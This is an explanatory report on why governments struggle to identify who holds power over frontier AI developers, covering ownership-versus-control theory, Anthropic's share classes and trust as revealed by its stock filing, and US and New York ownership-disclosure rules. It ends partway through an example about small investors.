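# Why governments struggle to identify who holds power over frontier AI development

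## What does it mean to hold power over frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. These models write software, do research and carry out long tasks on a user's behalf. The companies that train them are called frontier developers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts their number in the United States at five to ten, and the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The best known are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Chinese companies are not far behind. In March 2026, Alibaba and DeepSeek were in the top tier of a leaderboard on which people vote on models' answers, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from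 Stanford HAI, a Stanford University institute.

All of them need compute, the computing power that trains and runs the models, which comes from specialised chips in large data centres. Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to *Leading AI companies*, a dataset from the research organisation Epoch AI. Anthropic and OpenAI own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Some companies that rent out compute also compete with their customers. Google builds its own frontier models, and SpaceX rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI calculates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle)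 owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

A government can't determine who holds power over a frontier AI model just by looking up who owns the developer, because someone with no ownership stake may have much more say than the owner.

### Ownership and control

The classic account of that gap is *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), by the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means. Means had published the core of it a year earlier in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931), which distinguished three things that people tend to lump together as "owning a business". He used "ownership" for having an interest in a business, in the sense of expecting to benefit from it, "control" for having power over it, and "management" for running it from day to day. For example, when a child inherits a firm, the child owns it but a guardian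 controls it.

Means thought that, for practical purposes, a company is controlled by whoever has the actual power to choose a majority of its board of directors. He allowed for exceptions, such as a company so deep in debt that its bank dictates policy to the managers.

Sometimes this power rests on a legal right to cast a majority of the votes, which can be cheap to acquire. In the 1920s the investment bank Dillon Read controlled Dodge Brothers, a $130 million carmaker, with less than $2.25 million of stock, because four-fifths of the common shares carried no vote. A voting trust is cheaper still, since the trustees vote other people's shares and need not own any. Control can also exist in practice ("de facto") without a legal majority. John D. Rockefeller Jr. dominated Standard Oil of Indiana for years with 14.5% of the votes. When the chairman defied him in 1929, Rockefeller managed to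 oust him, but only after canvassing thousands of shareholders. Means doubted that someone less rich and prominent could have done this with the same stake.

His most useful case here is the Pennsylvania Railroad. A congressional committee traced the real owners behind the brokers and nominees on its share register. The largest held about a third of one per cent of the stock, and the top twenty together held 2.7%. This was about as good a record of ownership as any government could hope for, but it didn't identify a controller because no owner had control. The managers picked the people who cast absent shareholders' votes, those people elected the directors, and the directors kept the managers in their jobs. *Berle and Means revisited* (Mizruchi, 2004) recounts that Berle and Means put 88 of the 200 largest American corporations in this class. They were troubled that such managers answered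 neither to shareholders nor to the wider public. Historians have since argued over how common the pattern was, but *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* (Cheffins and Bank, 2009) reviews that literature and concludes that the separation of ownership and control is still a fair starting point.

Courts and legislatures have never fully settled how to test for control. *How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control* (Laster, 2026) describes two approaches in Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated. Under a formal approach, control depends on voting power over the board, and stakes below 35% are in effect ignored. Under a functional approach, control depends on who actually directs the company's conduct, and contracts, powerful jobs and past dealings count as well as votes. Laster, a Delaware judge, found that every comparable statute he examined was functional. Delaware's legislature has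 nonetheless written a formal definition of "controlling stockholder" into its corporate law.

The American rule on foreign investment, eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, shows how far a functional test can go. It defines control as the power to decide important matters, "whether or not exercised", through votes, board seats, contracts or other means. In one example, a foreign fund that holds 7% of a company's voting shares and can terminate its significant contracts controls the company. In another, a foreign investor with 13% and one of seven board seats does not have control.

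### Six sources of power

For a frontier developer, six kinds of power matter most. Shareholder votes are the familiar one: they elect directors and approve mergers.

The right to appoint a company's directors need not match ownership of its shares. *How Are U.S. Family Firms Controlled?* (Villalonga and Amit, 2009) treats board seats out of proportion to votes as a separate mechanism by which control can exceed a financial stake. In frontier AI, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of that company's directors, and a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of OpenAI's business. Both businesses are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies that must by law balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. This status widens what directors may consider, but it is not a form of public control,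 although it is easy to mistake for one. The public gets no vote or board seat, and in Delaware only shareholders above a minimum holding can sue to enforce the balance.

An investor can gain power over a developer by making funding conditional, because a developer that needs the money has good reason to meet the conditions. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion paid at once and the other $35 billion, in OpenAI's words, "when certain conditions are met". GeekWire reviewed Amazon's securities filings and found that the company had redacted the milestone that would oblige it to pay. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* reported that Amazon had invested the full sum by the end of July. This kind of power ends once the money is paid, so an inquiry that takes a year may be studying influence the investor no longer has.

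A compute supplier has power over a developer because the developer can't train or serve a model without chips, and can't replace hundreds of thousands of them in a week. How far the supplier can use that power depends on its contract with the developer.

Intellectual property rights let another company use a developer's models or the techniques behind them. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that its licence to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Microsoft is also OpenAI's primary cloud partner and a major shareholder, so it draws on at least three of the six sources of power.

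Power over frontier AI also includes the authority to train or release a model, which exposes everyone else to risk. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the capacity to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it while stopping still makes a difference. It argues that identifiable people should hold this control and answer for not using it. It also observes that different parties hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop. Outside evaluators, for instance, can examine a model and warn of problems, but they can't halt anything.

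### One company, several answers

At a hypothetical developer called Larch, an investor holds 30% of the shares, without votes, and the founders and staff hold the rest, with votes. A trust that owns no shares and takes no profits appoints three of Larch's five directors, and the voting shareholders elect the other two. One cloud provider supplies 90% of the compute. The chief executive approves each release. Under its contract, the investor has so far paid only a third of the money it promised and owes the rest when Larch reaches a revenue target. Under another contract, a software company has a six-year licence to Larch's models.

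The question of who holds power over Larch has six correct answers, each based on a different source of power. The founders and staff have the votes, and the trust chooses most of the board. The investor holds money it has yet to pay, and the cloud provider has the machines. The software company can build on the models even if Larch comes to object, and the chief executive decides what to release.

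Looking at a particular decision makes it easier to see who holds power. Suppose the chief executive plans to release a model tomorrow and the safety staff think it dangerous. The trust could replace its three directors, and the new board could dismiss the chief executive, but by then the model would already be released. The chief executive therefore has power over that decision, and the trust has almost none. Now suppose Larch wants to train a model that needs ten times its present compute. The cloud provider matters far more here, and if it stopped supplying Larch, the company would have only a tenth of its current capacity. A sale of the whole company would need approval from the board and the voting shareholders. The investor would receive 30% of the proceeds without having voted on the sale.

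By Means's test, the trust holds the power, because it is at the top of the chain and can in time replace everyone below it. But legal power at the top can fail in practice. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days, after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had no seat on OpenAI's board.

Whether an investor counts as a controller also depends on the legal test. Larch's investor would not count under a formal test, because it has no votes. But if it were foreign and could also veto the dismissal of senior executives, it would probably count under the foreign-investment rule. One of the rule's examples of control is an investor with that veto and a stake of only 9%.

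### Which authority sees what

No government department is responsible for finding out who holds power over a frontier developer, though several learn part of the answer through other work.

| Authority | What it exists to prevent | What it normally sees | What it normally misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities | Investors buying shares on false or missing information | Votes, directors and major contracts of listed companies | Most private companies; terms that companies redact |
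| Competition | Deals that weaken rivalry | Shares, board rights, supply terms and licences in a deal under review | Whatever lies outside the review |
| Charity | Misuse of charitable assets | A charity's right to appoint directors | Developers with no charity in their structure |
| AI safety | Harm from dangerous models | Safety plans, test results, some release decisions | Who funds, supplies and appoints |
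| Export control | Sensitive technology reaching foreign adversaries | Advanced chips and related technology going abroad | Compute and contracts that stay at home |

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission handles the work in the top row, and state attorneys general oversee charities, including OpenAI's. Britain's competition authority can examine a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another, a lower threshold than control. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the most capable models. The US Commerce Department licenses exports of advanced chips.

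No single authority sees everything, because each law addresses a particular harm, which determines what events bring officials in and what they may ask. A charity regulator has no reason to read a chip contract. An AI safety office may learn how a company tested a model, and perhaps how much compute went into it, without ever asking who could dismiss the person who approved the release. Authorities are least likely to see funding conditions and licences, which may appear in a securities filing or a merger inquiry but which nobody routinely collects. Confidentiality rules can also prevent authorities from sharing what they learn with each other.

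The foreign-investment rule comes closest to covering all six sources, but it applies only when a foreign investor is involved. Federal bank regulators, as Laster describes, have a single framework for presuming control based on a modest shareholding combined with other sources of influence, but frontier AI has no equivalent.

### Two explanations

One explanation for why governments struggle to identify who holds this power is that they lack information. Means remarked in 1931 that where control rests on private holdings, "its location may not be generally known (in fact, frequently it is not)", and the redacted Amazon milestone suggests that this has not changed much. Developers have also grown more secretive about their models. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, size or training time of several of their largest systems. Officials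 also may not understand the information they do receive. Ball and Ramakrishnan write of the government's "dearth of technical expertise" in this field.

The rival explanation is that governments know well enough who holds power but lack the legal authority or the will to act. Frontier AI is hard to hide. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points to its huge, visible and expensive infrastructure, and to a supply chain in which many steps have only one to three companies. In *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI* (2024), Myers West, a former adviser at the US Federal Trade Commission, treats the dominance of a few firms as plain fact. The problem she identifies is that these firms use their economic power to keep policy from disturbing their business. Political will can also change quickly, in ways that are hard to attribute to missing information.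 *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) notes that in January 2025 the Biden administration adopted export controls on the weights of certain advanced models (the learned numbers that make a model work). The next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, while keeping controls on chips.

The two explanations overlap when a government has no legal right to demand a contract and so doesn't know what is in it, because its lack of information results from a lack of authority. It therefore matters whether officials lacked the power to demand information or the power to act on it. The most informative cases are those in which officials did get the documents. A lack of information was the obstacle if they then identified who held power and acted on it, but not if they identified the holder and could not act or chose not to. Cases in which officials read everything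 and still could not decide who held power are harder to interpret, because the legal test may have been too vague or, as with Larch, there may have been no single holder.

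## What did Anthropic's stock market filing reveal about who controls it?

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 but kept the trust agreement private for three years. The agreement would show whether investors could change or abolish the trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described five trustees who would elect a growing number of the company's directors and eventually a majority. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), three lawyers who had advised Anthropic, presented this in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as an innovative way to get a company to develop AI safely and responsibly.

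Outsiders tried to work out who controls Anthropic from other documents and reached different conclusions. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found more protection in the company's charter, where changing the trust's rights required the support of 75% of the directors as well as a shareholder vote. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) covered an academic paper which held that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, published on 7 October, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found no way in the latest charter for shareholders to override the trust without its consent. loops reasoned that any such power had to be in the private trust agreement. The charter also mentioned a private voting agreement, which might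 have bound the trust in its choice of directors.

Two weeks later the terms were still secret, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article. By then the trust had the right to fill four of the seven board seats.

The rules came out on 26 October 2026 because Anthropic wanted to sell shares to the public, and American securities law requires companies doing so to publish a prospectus and their important contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, counted 33 exhibits, including the trust agreement and the founders' agreement. The Securities and Exchange Commission had probably seen some of this already, because Anthropic gave it a confidential draft at the start of June. But the prospectus carries a standard notice that no regulator has passed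 judgement on its accuracy.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's stock market filing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), sets out five classes of stock. Some carry a claim on the company's profits, some carry votes, and only Class A carries both.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
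| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, unless the law requires one |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (a single share) | None | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders (a single share) | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters only |

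The general vote covers almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic can issue as much new stock as it likes without reducing the founders' 50.1%.

An investor who owned 10% of the Class A shares would have 4.99% of the general vote, because Class A as a whole has 49.9%. The investor would have no vote on the four trust-elected directors and couldn't win a contest for the other three seats if the founders opposed the investor together.

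Even that much influence would be very expensive. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had sold 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. The percentages in the filing imply that the company has around 18 billion shares, of which perhaps 12 billion are Class A. So an investor who had bought every share in one of the largest stock offerings in history would have roughly the 10% in the example. Anthropic wrote in the filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any ...".

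The founders needed a special share because they own little of the company. According to Lichtenberg, each of the seven has about 240 million Class A shares, which together make up roughly a tenth of Anthropic. Before the filing, The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owned about 2%, one of the smallest stakes in recent decades for a founder taking a company public.

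The founders' stakes will also shrink, because each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the Class F share. If all seven did that, they would together own about 0.2% of the company and still have 50.1% of the general vote. Even Dillon Read held a larger share of Dodge Brothers, at a little under 2% of the carmaker's capital.

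Class N stock, by contrast, gives its holders a share of the profits but no vote on general matters. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, a newsletter article based on the final prospectus, puts Amazon's Class N stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, which together make up more than a quarter of the company. A Public Benefit Fund that Anthropic set up holds roughly another 5%, also as Class N, worth about $70 billion at the offer price.

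Class N shares have no votes, but they generally convert to Class A shares, which do, when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon therefore can't vote its stake but can sell it to people who could. Such a sale would dilute the votes of the other Class A holders. It wouldn't affect the founders' voting power, because Class A shares together can never carry more than 49.9% of the vote.

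### Who fills the seven board seats

The trust elects four directors. It has places for five trustees, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed the final prospectus. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on how many. They choose new trustees by majority vote, but must first notify the board's nominating and governance committee.

The current four trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The trust announced Stubbs's appointment only days before the filing (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

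One of the trust's four seats comes with an additional approval requirement, according to Zinner. If the trust needs someone else's agreement to fill that seat, it can fill only three of the seven seats by itself, one short of a majority.

Shareholders elect the other three directors in a general vote, and the founders hold enough votes to decide the result. Before the offering, common shareholders elected two of these directors (Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president), and investors with voting preferred stock elected the third, Yasmin Razavi. Under the new rules, those investors can no longer be sure of electing a director, although a public listing usually gives outside shareholders more say over a company.

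Four people are a majority of the founders, and three are a majority of the current trustees. If the trustees choose directors by majority, as they choose each other, then seven people who agreed could fill all seven board seats, although one seat requires an extra approval.

The trust's right to elect a majority of the board also doesn't give it a majority while one of its seats is empty. In early October, loops counted only three trust-elected directors: Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. The fourth seat had been vacant since a resignation in May. That left three directors elected by the trust and three by the shareholders, and the chief executive broke ties under the charter at the time. The trust could have gained a majority at any time by filling the seat.

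If those three trust-elected directors had voted to dismiss Dario Amodei and the other three had voted against it, the tie would have left him in his job, even though he couldn't have broken it himself. The rule didn't apply where he had a conflict of interest.

The trust can also block important company decisions, as Bilanz reported shortly before the filing. But Anthropic states in the filing that neither the trust nor its trustees have authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The trustees' influence comes mainly from choosing directors and giving advice. The directors supervise the executives, who run the company, including deciding how to train its models and when to release them.

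The filing does reveal one formal link running the other way. Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, normally expects independent directors to oversee nominations but exempts a "controlled company". KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder, on the nominating and governance committee. That committee is told in advance whom the trustees intend to appoint as a new trustee, which gives her time to object but not a veto.

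### If the founders disagree or leave

On the day of the filing, Wise (2026) wrote in *Anthropic IPO Live* that nobody would be able to outvote the seven founders. That is true as long as most of them agree on how to use the Class F share. If a majority of the continuing founders can't agree, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A shares.

If one founder had left and the other six were split three to three over a merger, the founders' 50.1% of the vote would be divided in the same proportions as the Class A vote. If Class A shares voted 70% in favour, the founders' votes would add 35.07 points in favour and 15.03 against to Class A's 34.93 and 14.97, and the merger would pass by 70 to 30. Class A holders therefore decide the outcome when the founders are deadlocked, and an investor with 10% of Class A has 10% of the vote instead of 4.99%.

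This won't happen often, because when seven people all vote yes or no, at least four must be on the same side. A deadlock can happen only if someone abstains, a departure leaves an even number of voters, or there are more than two options.

The Class F share disappears once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days. Until then, its 50.1% of the general vote does not shrink as founders leave. If only three remained, any two who agreed could decide that vote at a company worth well over a trillion dollars.

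After Class F has gone, the Class A shareholders will have the whole general vote, but the trust will still elect a majority of the board because its share has no expiry date. The board will also divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. Companies once used such staggered boards to slow down hostile takeovers, but most large American ones have since given them up. Even if the trust's share also disappeared, a buyer who held every vote would need two annual elections to replace a majority of the seven directors.

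### Amazon's cap and the charities' votes

Amazon has agreed to cap its stake in Anthropic at 12%, according to Rijo, but the final prospectus lists the stake as 14.6%. The figures may not conflict, because a cap can apply only to some kinds of share or to some purchases, and part of Amazon's stake came from notes that turned into shares when Anthropic went public. But an official who mistook the cap in the exhibits for the size of Amazon's holding would have underestimated it by billions of dollars. The difference matters little for control, because Amazon's shares are non-voting and don't count in a general vote.

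The filing also shows that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has the right to vote shares owned by two charities. The charities gave him irrevocable proxies, so they can't take that right back. A list of shareholders would show the charities as owners, but not that he votes their shares.

When the founders are united, the proxies hardly matter, because the Class F share decides the vote anyway. The proxies could matter in a deadlock, when the Class A vote settles the result, or once Class F is gone. The founders would still be a large voting bloc in either case, because they own perhaps a seventh of the Class A shares.

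### Founder control at other developers

Founders at several rivals also have far more votes than their investment would normally give them. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta through shares with extra voting power, and Elon Musk has a similar two-class share structure at SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, according to Benzinga. At Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held about half the votes through shares that carry ten votes each.

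Multiple classes of stock are also common outside AI. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 41% of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Big investors have opposed the trend for years but have kept buying the shares.

Anthropic spreads power more widely than Meta does. Mark Zuckerberg can elect Meta's whole board by himself. Dario Amodei needs at least three of his co-founders to direct the Class F share, and even then they can fill only three of the seven board seats. Anthropic's trust resembles the family trust at the New York Times, which holds shares that elect about 70% of the directors. But the Times family profits when the newspaper does, while Anthropic's trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company.

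Anthropic also goes further than its rivals in separating control from ownership. The usual extra-vote share is still a share in the business, and a founder who sells or gives away enough of them eventually loses control. The Class F share represents no investment, so the founders can give away nearly all their wealth in Anthropic without losing any of the 50.1%. The gap between ownership and control that troubled Berle and Means is as wide as it can be, since neither the founders' special share nor the trust's carries any claim on profits.

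### Protecting the mission, or a closed circle

Anthropic says it adopted these arrangements because investors might push it to put profit ahead of safety. In the filing, it describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation is little protection if shareholders can replace any director who puts the public's interest first.

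Anthropic could face considerable financial pressure. It has raised well over $100 billion from investors who expect a return and has committed to spending roughly $900 billion, mostly on compute. Existing investors had notice of the founders' plan for voting control, since The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking its shareholders to approve it. Investors who bought shares in November could read the terms first.

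This argument supports the trust better than it supports the founders' Class F share. The trust already keeps investors from electing a majority of the board, and its trustees don't gain when the share price rises, but the founders do. At the offer price, each founder held shares worth about $20 billion, and would have about $4 billion even after giving away 80%. The Class F share adds control over three more board seats and over questions that go to all shareholders, such as a sale of the company. This is a safeguard against a hostile buyer, but whether it also protects the mission depends on the founders continuing to care more about the mission than about money or being in charge.

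The main objection is that a few people choose one another. The trustees pick new trustees and elect most of the directors. The founders elect the rest, who have included two of the founders. Nobody outside these groups can remove any of them through an ordinary vote, not even the users, governments and members of the public the company says it exists to benefit. Popular AI argues that buying Anthropic's shares or paying for its products leaves largely the same people making decisions about Claude.

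The Pennsylvania Railroad's managers stayed in office in much the same way, by picking the people who chose the directors. Anthropic's arrangement is more open, because the rules are written down and the founders don't appoint the trustees. It is also harder to overturn, because the railroad's scattered shareholders could have joined forces and voted the managers out, whereas Anthropic's Class A shareholders can't do that however well they organise.

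Supporters could reply that somebody has to be at the top, and that voters, ministers and fund managers have no obvious claim to judge AI safety better than people who have worked on it for years. This is a fair defence of the founders, most of whom have spent their careers on AI, but a weaker defence of the trustees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document, concluded that the trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs made their names in global health, national security, economics and physics. They may well notice if a chief executive is misleading the board, but it is less obvious that they would recognise a dangerous model unless somebody inside the company explained the danger.

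### Two readings of the same documents

People who have studied Anthropic's prospectus and its exhibits still disagree about who controls the company. Under Means's test, the trust does, because it has the right to elect most of the board, and Nasdaq's rules support the same conclusion. Mowshowitz thinks the founders do. In his view, they will largely run the company for as long as they keep the Class F share, and they can overrule the trust with the employees' help. He expects the trust to take over only once enough founders have left.

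Both readings are reasonable. The trust has the final say over who fills most of the board seats. The founders run the company every day, decide the general vote and hold two board seats. With the documents already available, a regulator using a formal test of control would probably name the trust, while one using a functional test would have good grounds to name the founders.

Outsiders had been arguing since 2023 over the worry that investors would abolish the trust for profit. If Mowshowitz is right about the power to overrule, the filing largely settles that argument, and the people to watch now are the founders and staff.

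That makes Class E, the employees' stock, somewhat important, though it has attracted much less attention than the founders' share. It carries votes on a few protected matters, and employees who join a competitor lose it. OpenAI's staff got Sam Altman reinstated in 2023 by threatening to leave for Microsoft. Anthropic's employees have a formal vote, but they would lose it if they carried out a similar threat. They also work for the founders, who can promote or dismiss them, so they may not be much of a check on a founder who wants to bypass the trust.

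Even a reader who knew every clause would be left with some uncertainty. Anthropic has planned for the possibility that someone with no commitment to its mission acquires the trust's share. The directors would still have to follow the company's public-benefit provisions, according to the Reuters report. But the new holder could choose most of those directors, and people can honestly disagree about what benefits humanity, so a duty to weigh the public good would do little to restrain directors chosen for their views on it.

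The documents also cannot show how the people involved would behave in a serious dispute. Trustees with the legal right to replace the directors might hesitate if the staff backed the founders, and the founders might give way to avoid a public quarrel, even with 50.1% of the vote. The supplier contracts reveal even less because Anthropic blacked out some of the most useful terms, including the revenue targets on which part of Google's funding depends. The filing therefore shows that Google has no general vote, but not how close Anthropic is to missing a target that would let Google withhold that funding.

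## Must AI companies tell governments who owns them?

Anthropic had to make its investors and contracts public because it wanted to list its shares. A listed company in the United States must publish audited accounts, its important contracts and, every year, the name of anyone who holds more than 5% of a class of its voting shares. It must also publish the stakes of its directors and top executives.

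A private company has to tell the public almost nothing about who owns it. When it raises money, it usually files a short notice with the Securities and Exchange Commission that gives the amount and names its directors and executives, but not its investors. Most states collect no information about shareholders, according to *Corporate Transparency* (2026), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress. Delaware asks a corporation for the name or address of at least one director or officer.

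A private company can become subject to public-company reporting rules without listing its shares, but this depends largely on how many shareholders it has. According to the blogger dornamoini, in *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars*, a company with $10 million in assets must start reporting once it has 2,000 shareholders on its register, or 500 who are not "accredited" (broadly, wealthy people and institutions). Employees who receive shares as pay mostly don't count, and a fund normally counts as one shareholder however many people have invested in it. Dornamoini points out that a company with 200 institutional shareholders could be worth $500 billion and still be below the thresholds.

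### The federal ownership register

The Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021, required most private companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a unit of the US Treasury. A beneficial owner is someone who ultimately owns or controls a company, even if the share register lists another name. The Act defined this as any individual who owned or controlled at least 25% of the company or exercised "substantial control" over it. Congress wanted to catch money launderers and tax cheats who hide behind shell companies, which exist only on paper. Investigators could search FinCEN's database, which was closed to the public.

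The Act did not cover the big AI companies. It exempted 23 kinds of organisation, mostly because another regulator already collected similar information. One exemption was for "large operating companies", meaning those that had an American office, employed more than 20 people full-time and took in over $5 million a year. OpenAI and Anthropic were far larger than this by the end of 2024, when older companies were due to report. Open Ownership (2025), a non-profit that advises governments on ownership registers, thought this exemption less justified than most, since large companies in other countries have been involved in money laundering.

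The Act probably covered some smaller entities that matter to frontier AI. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised billions of dollars before it had anything to sell, so it may well have had too little income to qualify as a large operating company. A holding company with no staff, which founders might use to hold a special class of shares, would generally have had to report too, as would some of the one-off vehicles through which people buy stakes in private developers.

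In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, along with all US persons, from beneficial ownership reporting. By GAO's count, this released over 99% of the entities that previously had to report. FinCEN had identified about 32.6 million reporting companies under the original rule and expected about 20,000 under the new one. The exemption became permanent on 14 August 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in an American state still have to report, and they need to name only owners who aren't US persons. FinCEN also said it would delete the information US persons had already given it.

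Foreign owners can avoid even this remaining duty by forming a new company in Delaware instead of registering a foreign one there. The new company counts as domestic and is exempt, even if foreigners own all of it.

On 27 October 2026, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn the exemption, as Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* describes. They argue that FinCEN had no authority to exempt nearly everyone Congress meant to cover. The exemption remains in force while the case proceeds. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026), FinCEN is due to finish deleting the data in February 2027. Unless the court stops the deletion, the data could be gone before the states win.

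This is fairly good evidence that governments sometimes lack the will to find out who owns companies. The Treasury had the legal power to collect the information, and a federal appeals court upheld the Act in December 2025. About 6 million companies had filed by late 2024, according to Open Ownership. The Treasury also disagreed with GAO's recommendation that it work out how to address the gaps its exemption had left. But the episode is weaker evidence about frontier AI than about shell companies, because the largest developers were exempt from the start.

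### New York's disclosure rule

New York will soon require large frontier developers to disclose who owns them. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and adds section 1428 to the state's General Business Law. Under that section, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026).

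New York's RAISE Act defines a developer as "large" if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. Registration had opened by mid-November, EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). California's similar law, SB 53, has no such requirement, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*.

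A private developer must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who did so in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list includes only current beneficial owners of 50% or more. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the frontier model changes owners or anything they reported changes materially.

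| Rule | Who must report | Which owners | Who can see the names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal securities law | Listed companies | More than 5% of a class of voting shares | Everyone |
| Corporate Transparency Act, as first applied | Most small private companies | Individuals with 25% or substantial control | Investigators and some others |
| Corporate Transparency Act since 2025 | Some foreign companies registered in a US state | As above, but no US persons | As above |
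| New York, private developer | Large frontier developers | 5% or more, now or in the past five years | The state office; perhaps the public |
| New York, listed developer or parent | Large frontier developers | 50% or more | The state office; perhaps the public |

The five-year look-back is useful because it covers important investors that have since sold their stakes. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX bought a large stake in Anthropic before collapsing in 2022, and its bankruptcy estate sold the remainder, about 8% of the company, in 2024. The biggest buyer was a company belonging to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund. Outsiders could follow the sale because it went through a bankruptcy court. If Anthropic were still private in January 2027, it would have to name FTX in its statement.

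As a listed company, Anthropic won't have to name its owners to New York, including Amazon and Google, although each owns well over 5%. New York loses little information, because Anthropic's prospectus already gives both stakes. Google DeepMind can just name its parent company. The rule matters most for a large developer that stays private, such as OpenAI. Microsoft's and the OpenAI Foundation's big stakes in OpenAI are already public, so the most useful part of its statement would be the names of any other investors above 5%.

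The penalty for failing to file, or for leaving false information uncorrected, is $1,000 a day. That is $365,000 a year, or about five minutes of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at last summer's rate. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and Wiley's summary counts a missing disclosure statement as a violation. Operating in New York without a current statement would also be illegal, which may worry a developer's lawyers and investors more than the fine.

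The state office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, but it is less clear whether the list will include their owners. No provision expressly requires it to. However, the law forbids the office to publish the developers' contact details, and that ban would seem unnecessary if the list were only going to contain company names.

### Ten small investors and one special share

A private developer could have ten investors who each own 4.9% of the company, or 49% together, and its statement would name none of them. If a few thousand employees held the other 51% in small amounts, the ten investors could win almost any shareholder vote by acting together.

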